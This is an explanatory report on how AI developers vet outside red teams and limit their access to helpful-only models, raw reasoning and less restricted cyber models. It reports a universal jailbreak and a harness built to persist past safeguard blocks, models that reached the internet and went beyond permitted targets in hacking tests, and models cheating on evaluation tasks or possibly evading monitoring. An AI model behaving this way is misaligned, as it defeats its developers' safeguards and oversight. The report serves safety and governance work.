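# Vetting outside red teams and limiting their access to AI models with elevated privileges

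## Why outside testers get more access than attackers have

Companies that develop advanced AI models let outside people and organisations test them, often before release. These outside testers typically check whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the protections around the model would stop that person. Much of the work is red teaming, which means attacking a system, or trying to make it do harm, to find its weaknesses.

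For some of these tests, developers supply a version of the model that the public cannot get, with protections switched off or internal workings visible. This version could do damage if a tester misused it or lost control of it. Developers therefore vet testers by checking their identity, expertise, interests and security before granting access. They also limit what each tester receives, ideally by following the security rule of least privilege, which gives each person only the access a task needs and only for as long as the task takes.

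### Who the testers are

Some testers are individuals. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who together spoke 45 languages. They had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of its safety training, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For GPT-5, the company invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help an expert or a novice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

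Other testers are organisations. Irregular, a firm, runs hacking tests. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Governments have their own testers, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers "frequently" supplied it with models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found only a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies doing this work.

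### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether its protections hold against attack. Developers usually evaluate capability first. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they add protections and test those. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes this sequence in its account of practice among the large developers that belong to the industry body.

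If a tester asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, the refusal is a good result for the developer in a safeguard test, but it spoils a capability evaluation because the model might have been able to answer perfectly. OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), therefore asks evaluators to report how many of their samples were compromised by refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model version with limited safety training may help testers measure underlying capability, while testers attacking the safeguards should face representative safeguards.

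### What a developer can change for a tester

A request to a public AI product meets several safeguards. A classifier, a separate filter that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited content, may stop the request before it reaches the model. The model may refuse, as the developer trained it to, or another classifier may block its answer. Monitoring systems may flag the exchange, and after enough flags the developer may close the account.

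The developer can remove each of these safeguards separately. With the classifiers off, every request reaches the model, but the trained refusals remain. A helpful-only model lacks those refusals too, because the developer trains it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also suspend account bans so that a tester who triggers repeated warnings can keep working.

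Developers can also show testers a model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought, the final version of the model and a "railfree" version. It received all of this through an API, which lets a tester's software send requests while the model stays on the developer's servers.

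A developer may give testers access to the numbers behind a model's text. Log-probabilities show how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text. Activations are the values inside the network as it processes an input, and gradients show how small changes to the network would change its output. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it on their own. A developer may also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses.

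Researchers classify access as black-box (seeing only a model's outputs), grey-box (seeing or adjusting some of its internals) or white-box (full access to its weights and internals), but they disagree about which kinds of access belong in each category. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count helpful-only models and raw reasoning as black-box and fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count raw reasoning as grey-box and put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

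Whether a tester has black-box or grey-box access is a poor guide to how dangerous that access is. A tester with black-box access to a helpful-only model can ask it for help with a cyberattack and expect an answer. A tester with grey-box access who reads the log-probabilities of a fully protected model gets the same refusals as everyone else, but may learn more about how the developer built it.

Outside testers may also get the model before release, when the developer can still hold it back if they find a fault. Brundage and colleagues report that such access has only rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Developers may also give testers information, such as the results of their own tests, the design of the safeguards or the internal policy on what the model should refuse.

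### Elevated privileges depend on the adversary

A tester has elevated privileges when they have access that the likely adversary would not. The likely adversary is the attacker the test simulates, described by skill, resources and access to the model. The same login can therefore give a tester elevated privileges in one threat scenario but not in another.

Take a tester who can use a helpful-only model through an API, with no fine-tuning and no view of internals.

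| Likely adversary | What the adversary has | The tester's access in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | The released model with its safeguards on | Greater, because the tester meets no trained refusals |
| Customer who can fine-tune | The released model, plus further training on the customer's data | Possibly greater, depending on whether fine-tuning can remove the refusals and which filters stay on |
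| Thief who has the weights | The whole model on the thief's own computers | Smaller, because the tester cannot retrain the model, inspect it or run it out of the developer's sight |

Microsoft's cloud customers, who could fine-tune GPT-4o, are a real example of the customer in the middle row. Charnock and colleagues cite that service, and they consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators when users can fine-tune too. A tester with the helpful-only model has more access than these customers do if the developer screens their training data and filters their outputs. But if a customer can train the refusals away and no filter catches the results, the customer has roughly the same access as the tester and can also train the model for a particular crime.

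When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can do what a thief could do with stolen weights. Access before publication gives testers a head start, but no version of the model gives them more than an attacker could make from the published weights.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), advises developers to consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API up to the code and parameters, and to determine the lowest level at which a red team can reach its goal. If the red team needs the weights to succeed, the developer has a reason to guard them, but if the public API is enough, the model is not ready to be offered through it.

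### The case for extra access

The main argument for giving outside testers more access than attackers have is that safeguards hide part of what a model can do, so an evaluation that leaves them on will tend to underestimate its capabilities. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year of testing, says that for high-quality results evaluators need a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one for release, safeguards they can turn on and off, and the ability to fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that results depend heavily on the evaluator's prompting techniques. Access to internals gives evaluators other ways to examine the model.

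A model's raw reasoning can give an evaluator reason to doubt a result when its answers alone would not. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might cause it to lose abilities or have its release blocked. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples.

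Even testers with generous access may not find the limit of what a model can do. In UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Testing a helpful-only model on a small budget therefore gives only a lower bound on its capabilities.

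Extra access also compensates for testers' limited time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI says its most thorough tests can take several weeks, and attackers can keep trying for as long as a model is on the market. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker, and make up for any shortfall with more access or an easier task. On this view, elevated privileges offset the tester's other disadvantages without making the tester stronger than the attacker overall.

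When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, it had helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its account bans for the testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that these were "conditions that real-world attackers would not have access to" and says they made the red teaming more efficient. Between May and August, the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes, changes in enforcement and retrained classifiers. This is OpenAI's account of its own programme, but the repairs are concrete enough to count in the programme's favour.

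Safeguards that hold at release may also fail a month later, when somebody publishes a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past them. UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce prohibited hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. Someone who stole the model's weights could soon get around the safeguards without a jailbreak. Testing the model without safeguards shows what either attacker would gain. It is weaker evidence of the current danger from anonymous users, who still have to get past the safeguards.

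### The case for limits

Testers can abuse their access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. An honest tester's access can also be stolen, and a stolen login for a helpful-only model is worth more to a criminal than one for the public product. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes unauthorised use, in which people misuse access they legitimately hold, from unauthorised access, in which an intruder gets in. Background checks on testers address misuse but do little against intruders, so protection against intruders depends on the tester's own computer security.

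Information can also leak after a tester's access ends. A tester who has probed the classifiers knows where they are weak, and notes on how to bypass them would help an attacker. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, which interests competitors, and an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally pass one firm's methods to another. UK AISI treats its own results as a hazard because its work may produce systems more dangerous than the ones it received. It therefore divides its staff into groups with access by role and uses code names for each main AI company and each pre-release test.

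The model itself may do damage during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during hacking tests at Irregular and UK AISI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards reached the public internet and went beyond the permitted targets.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage the security risks with tools that other industries already use, such as expiring accounts, audit trails, non-disclosure agreements and work on the developer's premises. Their argument is persuasive for theft of the model, since an API keeps the weights on the developer's servers and the developer can cut the connection. An API does much less to prevent misuse of a helpful-only model, which is meant to answer harmful requests. To prevent that, the developer depends on vetting and on records of what the tester did, but testers have reasons to resist being logged. UK AISI wants guarantees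 against logging so that developers cannot learn its test questions, and OpenAI has agreed to keep no data for some evaluators "where needed". Such promises also make it harder for the developer to detect abuse. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before the summer's incidents, and do not discuss the challenge of a model breaking out of its test.

Developers can sometimes answer a safety question without giving outsiders anything dangerous. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them for harm itself to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and asked outsiders to review the method and results. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could have run the training, so OpenAI lost little by doing it in-house. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that methodology reviews cannot catch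 faults that emerge only when somebody runs the test.

For everything else, the stated policy is to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get the minimum information necessary and to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. OpenAI says it provides public or production-ready models by default and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

### Which tests need it

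The case for giving testers helpful-only models and disabling classifiers is strongest for capability evaluations. If the likely adversary could fine-tune the model or steal it, these evaluations need to include fine-tuning too. Tests for deception or deliberate underperformance require the model's raw reasoning, and access to its activations may help. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

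A test of the complete safeguards should instead give testers what a real attacker would have. OpenAI says that "safeguard testing should match the adversary." Too small a budget makes the protections look better than they are, and too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, shows how much a team can find without having safeguards removed. CAISI's early access helped it understand the design, but it attacked the released system. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

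Testers looking for faults in one part of a safeguard system may need the other parts turned off. If a classifier blocks everything they send, they can't learn whether the monitor behind it works. But turning parts off makes the test less realistic. Towards the end of the 2025 work on biological safeguards, UK AISI could find universal attacks on the full system only with sophisticated techniques, and triggered many moderation flags in the process. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have lost the account along the way. That is reasonable for an attacker who develops the method alone on OpenAI's service. It is less reassuring if someone else has already developed and published an attack, a possibility the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to take into account.

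Testing models both with and without safety mitigations avoids some of the difficulty. Cybersecurity and biology organisations did this for GPT-5 so that they could compare what the model was able to do with what the safeguards let through. Some questions can't be answered by testing any version of the model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported similar behaviour. If a later model appears better behaved, it might only have become better at evading the developer's monitoring. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

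## How OpenAI and other developers choose outside red teamers

A developer that lets outsiders test a model has to choose the testers and decide which version they get. OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and its publications since then show how its approach developed.

### The GPT-4 red team and the open call of 2023

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI chose them for their earlier research or experience in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk, international security and long-term AI risk, and acknowledged that this biased the group.

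The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards. One of them asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with kitchen supplies. The early model answered with steps and a chemical scheme, while the version of 14 March 2023 refused. Between the two versions, OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and test data to improve the model's refusals. The experts had elevated privileges because the public could only ever use the later version.

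Later in 2023 OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it did not have to start recruiting again before each major release. Its open call (OpenAI, 2023) listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology and child safety. OpenAI looked for demonstrated expertise, diverse backgrounds, fluency in more than one language and "no conflicts of interest". Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI decided which members to call on and paid them for each project. Members might work as little as five hours a year. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which required them to keep what they learned secret, sometimes indefinitely.

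### How a threat model becomes a team

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method the company had developed by then. Before a campaign, OpenAI's staff work out who might cause which harm with the model, a step called threat modelling. They consider where they expect new abilities, where earlier models had problems with content rules and how people are likely to use the product. In cybersecurity, for instance, they ask whether the model makes attacks faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise.

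The answers determine which experts OpenAI looks for. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The campaign for o1, a family of reasoning models, covered jailbreaks, attack planning, natural science and AI research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

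OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside red teamers then refine or widen those priorities. If the staff overlook a danger, the team may have no specialist to look for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving some red teamers open-ended instructions.

OpenAI also seeks out experts itself. The duties in its advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* include identifying outside experts who could improve the company's understanding of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. OpenAI has not said how many of its testers it finds this way and how many apply.

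### Choosing the version

Ahmad and colleagues sort model versions by how many protections are in place and list the advantages and drawbacks of testing each. Testing a version without any mitigations shows the developer the model's raw abilities early on, but the findings may be out of date by release. It can also understate what the model can do, because that version lacks the later training that makes a model useful. Helpful-only models mostly avoid this problem because they get that training.

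Red teamers can test whether a model with some mitigations refuses the requests it should. A version with all its model and system protections is closer to the released product, but may still lack the detection and account enforcement that users will face. The full set of safeguards is in place only at release, when the public also has access.

The listed drawbacks all concern the usefulness of the results or the extra engineering work, not the risk that a tester misuses the model or loses control of a login. In 2024, then, OpenAI explained its choice of model version mainly in terms of research design.

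### Hazards in the findings

Ahmad and colleagues discuss the security of what red teamers find, because a little-known jailbreak could help criminals if it got out. They call this an information hazard and say that managing it requires control of information, stringent access protocols and responsible disclosure. They do not describe the protocols.

The paper also warns of "picking early winners". Red teamers often have research interests or other stakes of their own, and early access may give them an unfair advantage over rivals in science or business. The paper says somebody needs to address this but offers no remedy. The 2023 call's demand for no conflicts of interest is hard to meet, because the people best able to judge a model's help with biology, for example, are often those whose own work would benefit from it.

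The pool of suitable people may also shrink as models improve, because red teamers must know more to judge how dangerous an answer is and work harder to get past the safeguards. Some of the work is unpleasant because it involves thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

### What has changed since 2024

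By November 2025, OpenAI was describing a wider set of outside tests. It distinguished red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from independent evaluations by outside laboratories, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field.

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. The tester must keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, its own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract. It may use confidential information only for that work and must have procedures to minimise unauthorised use or disclosure. In one extract, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish. It offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results.

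The extracts include no technical standard for testers' own computers. OpenAI says that sensitive access requires "strict security measures" and that it keeps updating them, but it doesn't say what they are.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers how to run a valid test, not how to select the tester, but it shows that testing now takes more skill than it used to. Many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot that answers questions. Current models use tools to work through long tasks, so the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry. UK AISI built its own harness with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to strengthen its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The harness kept the jailbreak going when the safeguards blocked an attempt.

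Evaluators must also be able to recognize when a high score is misleading. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after its reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of them. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks those who test capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex. Experts with no technical ability, who were welcome under the 2023 call, could still judge a model's answers on biology but could not run a test like UK AISI's alone.

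### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of an assessor

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to know both AI and the danger they are testing for. Assessors who repeat a developer's biology tests need a biologist's knowledge and an understanding of AI systems and statistics. Those who attack safeguards need red-teaming experience and enough specialist knowledge to find unusual ways round a filter, such as using an alternative notation for a chemical.

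The report also calls for independent judgment. Assessors who repeat a developer's tests must have had no part in the model's development, and those who review its overall safety argument must be independent enough to challenge its assumptions. But the report allows a developer's own staff to run some open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the team that did the original testing. It sets no rule on conflicts of interest, such as limits on payments, shareholdings or work for competitors.

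Assessors should follow strict rules for handling data, honour confidentiality agreements and control who can access sensitive information. The Forum specifically says they should give sufficient security guarantees when they test models with fewer safety mitigations than the release version. It does not define "sufficient", and it describes qualification and accreditation standards for the field as still at an early stage. Few experts have both the technical skill and the specialist knowledge, so a developer that applied all these criteria strictly would have few candidates.

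### Vetted testers who get the ordinary product

A developer may vet people carefully and still give them access only to the public product, as OpenAI does in its biology bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults in its biological safeguards. The first version for GPT-5.5 opened for applications in April 2026 and covered only the model in the Codex desktop application, according to Cyber Security News (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that got the model to answer all of the program's five biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation.

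For its bounty, OpenAI invited people from a "vetted list" of trusted biology red teamers and reviewed applications from others. In July it made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, must already have a ChatGPT account, and sign an NDA if accepted (OpenAI, 2026). Under the April terms, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

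These testers face the same safeguards as a real attacker, so the bounty gives them no elevated privileges. Screening them still makes sense because a successful participant ends up with a working method for getting dangerous biological information out of a product on the market. Vetting for the bounty protects the findings, while vetting for access to a helpful-only model also has to protect the model. The GPT-4 experts received both vetting and elevated access, but the bounty shows that a developer can decide on the two separately.

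Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced on 27 July 2026, also separates funding from access. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can take part directly in Microsoft's red teaming. The gift to the University of Washington was $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*).

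The gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards its products. A laboratory should therefore find it easier to criticise the company than it would under contract, although Microsoft still chose the recipients. For the specialist network, Microsoft names the kinds of expertise it wants, including languages and regional knowledge. In the announcement, it does not describe a vetting procedure or say which model versions the specialists will receive.

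### Checks on skill and checks on trust

Some of these checks show whether a person can do the work, and others help the developer judge whether to trust that person with what they receive and find. Developers have published much more about the skill checks.

| Check | Bears on | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Skill | The fields OpenAI recruits from, and its request for evidence of experience | How it ranks applicants |
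| Ability to test models | Skill | The Frontier Model Forum's criteria and OpenAI's advice on valid tests | Any minimum standard for being chosen |
| Conflicts of interest | Trust | The "no conflicts" criterion of 2023 | What counts as a conflict, and who checks |
| Confidentiality | Trust | The use of NDAs, and extracts from some contracts | The full contracts, and how OpenAI would detect a breach |
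| Identity and background | Trust | The name and affiliation that bounty applicants supply | Whether OpenAI verifies them or looks further into a red teamer's past |
| Computer security | Trust | The general requirements of OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum | The actual measures, and whether anyone inspects them |

An affiliation can help a developer judge both expertise and trustworthiness, since a post at a biology laboratory suggests knowledge and gives the developer an employer to call. Experience does not establish good faith, though, and an NDA gives the developer grounds to act after a leak but does little to help it judge beforehand who is likely to cause one. OpenAI checks customers' identities before they can use its less restricted cyber models, but it has not said whether red teamers go through a similar procedure.

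Developers have some reason to keep quiet about background checks, because an impostor could prepare for them. That does not explain why they would withhold their definition of a conflict of interest or their grounds for turning people down.

### The objection that developers can exclude critics

A developer that chooses its own testers can leave out people who might embarrass it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's programmes. Applicants without such contacts may hear nothing or get a rejection without reasons. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) adds that favouritism and unbalanced representation are more likely when companies choose the testers.

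The evidence of favouritism is thin. Longpre and co-authors drew it from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. They also accept that backlogs may partly explain why some applicants get no reply. As long as developers do not publish their criteria or explain rejections, outsiders have no good way to tell whether an unanswered applicant was deliberately excluded or the admissions team was overworked.

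There is firmer evidence that researchers outside the programmes risk having their accounts suspended. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies and found that their terms of service forbid much of what a red teamer does, including jailbreaking. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Partly for this reason, much independent research used Meta's Llama models, whose weights researchers could download and attack on their own machines.

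Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting faults. It would treat the work as authorised under US computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Researchers would report what they find promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. Researchers could still face criminal prosecution.

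The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, so that it no longer controlled all the vetting. Each institution would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. This arrangement would fail if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. A company unwilling to share the decision could instead publish its selection criteria, give reasons within a fixed time and offer an appeal to researchers whose accounts it had suspended.

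More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the idea. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, and Anthropic later started a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and they want governments to require safe harbours if companies do not adopt them.

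### Whether a safe harbour could cover elevated access

The security objection is that a developer cannot easily tell an honest researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Klyman and colleagues recognise this difficulty and respond that the protection applies only to people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, and who can justify their conduct afterwards.

For public models, a promise not to sue honest researchers gives up very little security, because someone seeking help with a pathogen is unlikely to hold back for fear of breaching the terms of service. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is riskier, because anyone whose account OpenAI will not suspend has a small elevated privilege, like the one it gave UK AISI in 2025. Some advance screening is reasonable for that protection, and a university could do it. Reinstating researchers after an appeal would be less risky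 than exempting them from suspension, because the suspension would still interrupt an attack.

Before giving anyone access to a helpful-only model, a developer would need to know who the person was, what they planned to do and how well they could protect the access. Reviewing their conduct afterwards could come too late, because the model might already have answered dangerous questions from someone posing as a researcher. A university might be able to establish who the person was and what they planned. But it would also have to secure its systems to the level the Frontier Model Forum expects and answer for misuse of a far more dangerous model, so many universities would probably refuse.

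Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to publicly released systems and do not claim a right to helpful-only models. They say that if companies choose to offer earlier or deeper access, protected accounts are a precondition for wider participation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists freedom from commercial and contractual ties to developers as one strength of third-party evaluation. A tester who signs an NDA to get a helpful-only model gives up some of that freedom.

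The procedural half of the proposal could apply to elevated access without this difficulty. A developer could publish its criteria for access to helpful-only models, answer applicants by a set date and give reasons. An independent body could hear appeals about favouritism, while the developer kept the final decision on security. Critics could then see whether a developer had rejected them over their skills, their computer security or a conflict of interest, and contest the decision on those grounds.

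## OpenAI's identity checks for less restricted cyber models

OpenAI has published much more about how it vets customers for its cyber models than about how it vets red teamers. Most of these customers use the models to look for faults in software that they own or have permission to test, not to test the models themselves. Some of that work requires weaker safeguards than the public gets, so OpenAI has to ask these customers many of the questions it would ask an outside tester.

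### From one pilot to two tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. A request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a developer who wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to use them. Because of that ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm had obstructed good-faith work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked. It still barred trusted users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

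The wider security programme, Daybreak, followed in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

The tiers loosen different safeguards. System-level filters screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Blue removes those filters, but the model still refuses what OpenAI trained it to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and to be better at finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks that exploit them.

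OpenAI compared the models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access made almost no difference to these requests, though it may help with milder work that the filters had blocked. One sample prompt was a request for a tool to get around the Mac's password store and decrypt a browser's cookies. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, could use such a tool to show a client what an intruder might take. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request even with Blue access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

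These figures measure the models' willingness to help. The models differed much less in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but Sol did best on the standard-length version of a harder exploit test. The main benefit to Red customers in August was therefore a model that refused less often.

OpenAI had a stronger reason to restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, because it was better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI rated its hacking ability Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The new model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that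 OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of the danger of misuse.

| Access | Who may have it | What it opens | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Any user | General models with standard safeguards | Secure coding, code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Malware analysis, incident response and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency |
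| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Red with a further approval | Red customers whom OpenAI has approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber | The same work with a stronger model |

In August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from businesses, although some individuals have access by exception.

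### One applicant's path to the highest tier

A penetration tester at a small security firm who has an ordinary ChatGPT account and wants to use GPT-6 Cyber can apply for Blue on her own. OpenAI first requires a paid plan and stronger account security, including at least one physical security key, a small device that proves her identity when she signs in. She can no longer sign in with a password or with codes sent by text or email. These measures make it hard for a criminal to get into her account with a stolen password, but they help much less if malware on her laptop takes over after she has signed in, or if she lets somebody else use the account.

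The applicant then verifies her identity. This helps show that she is a real person and gives OpenAI someone to pursue if something goes wrong, which may deter some abuse. It cannot establish her intentions, since a criminal may have genuine identity documents and an honest applicant's intentions may change later. OpenAI may still reject her after she has completed every step.

Approval for Blue does not give her firm access to Red, so the firm has to apply for Red. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the firm, its cybersecurity capabilities and the work it plans to do. It also considers risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. A purchase alone does not guarantee access.

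The application gives OpenAI evidence that the firm has a professional reason to use the model and that someone in authority supports the request. It cannot show how each employee will behave or whether every future client will have agreed to a test. The legal attestations OpenAI asks for are only the customer's own statements.

Once OpenAI approves the firm for Red, staff must sign in through the firm's identity system with multi-factor authentication, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Reduced refusals remain off by default. The firm can enable them for chosen employees or software projects, and testers using the Codex app must also switch them on. This is close to least privilege, provided the firm's administrators enable them for only a few employees and projects.

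To use GPT-6 Cyber, the firm needs another approval, and OpenAI verifies that the firm has completed a required security setup. API requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied the firm's access key could not use it from elsewhere. An intruder already inside the firm's network might still be able to send requests from an approved address. As best practice, OpenAI recommends running security work in a sandbox, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and testing the sandbox regularly. A firm could pass the identity checks without taking these precautions.

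OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on other safeguards alongside them.

### Monitoring and loss of access

Approved customers are still monitored and must follow OpenAI's rules against cyber abuse, and some of their requests may be blocked even under Red. Approval does not include an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data. Customers who have such an agreement must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

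Checks on customers do not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, so OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use Codex's auto-review mode, which examines actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. The company also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

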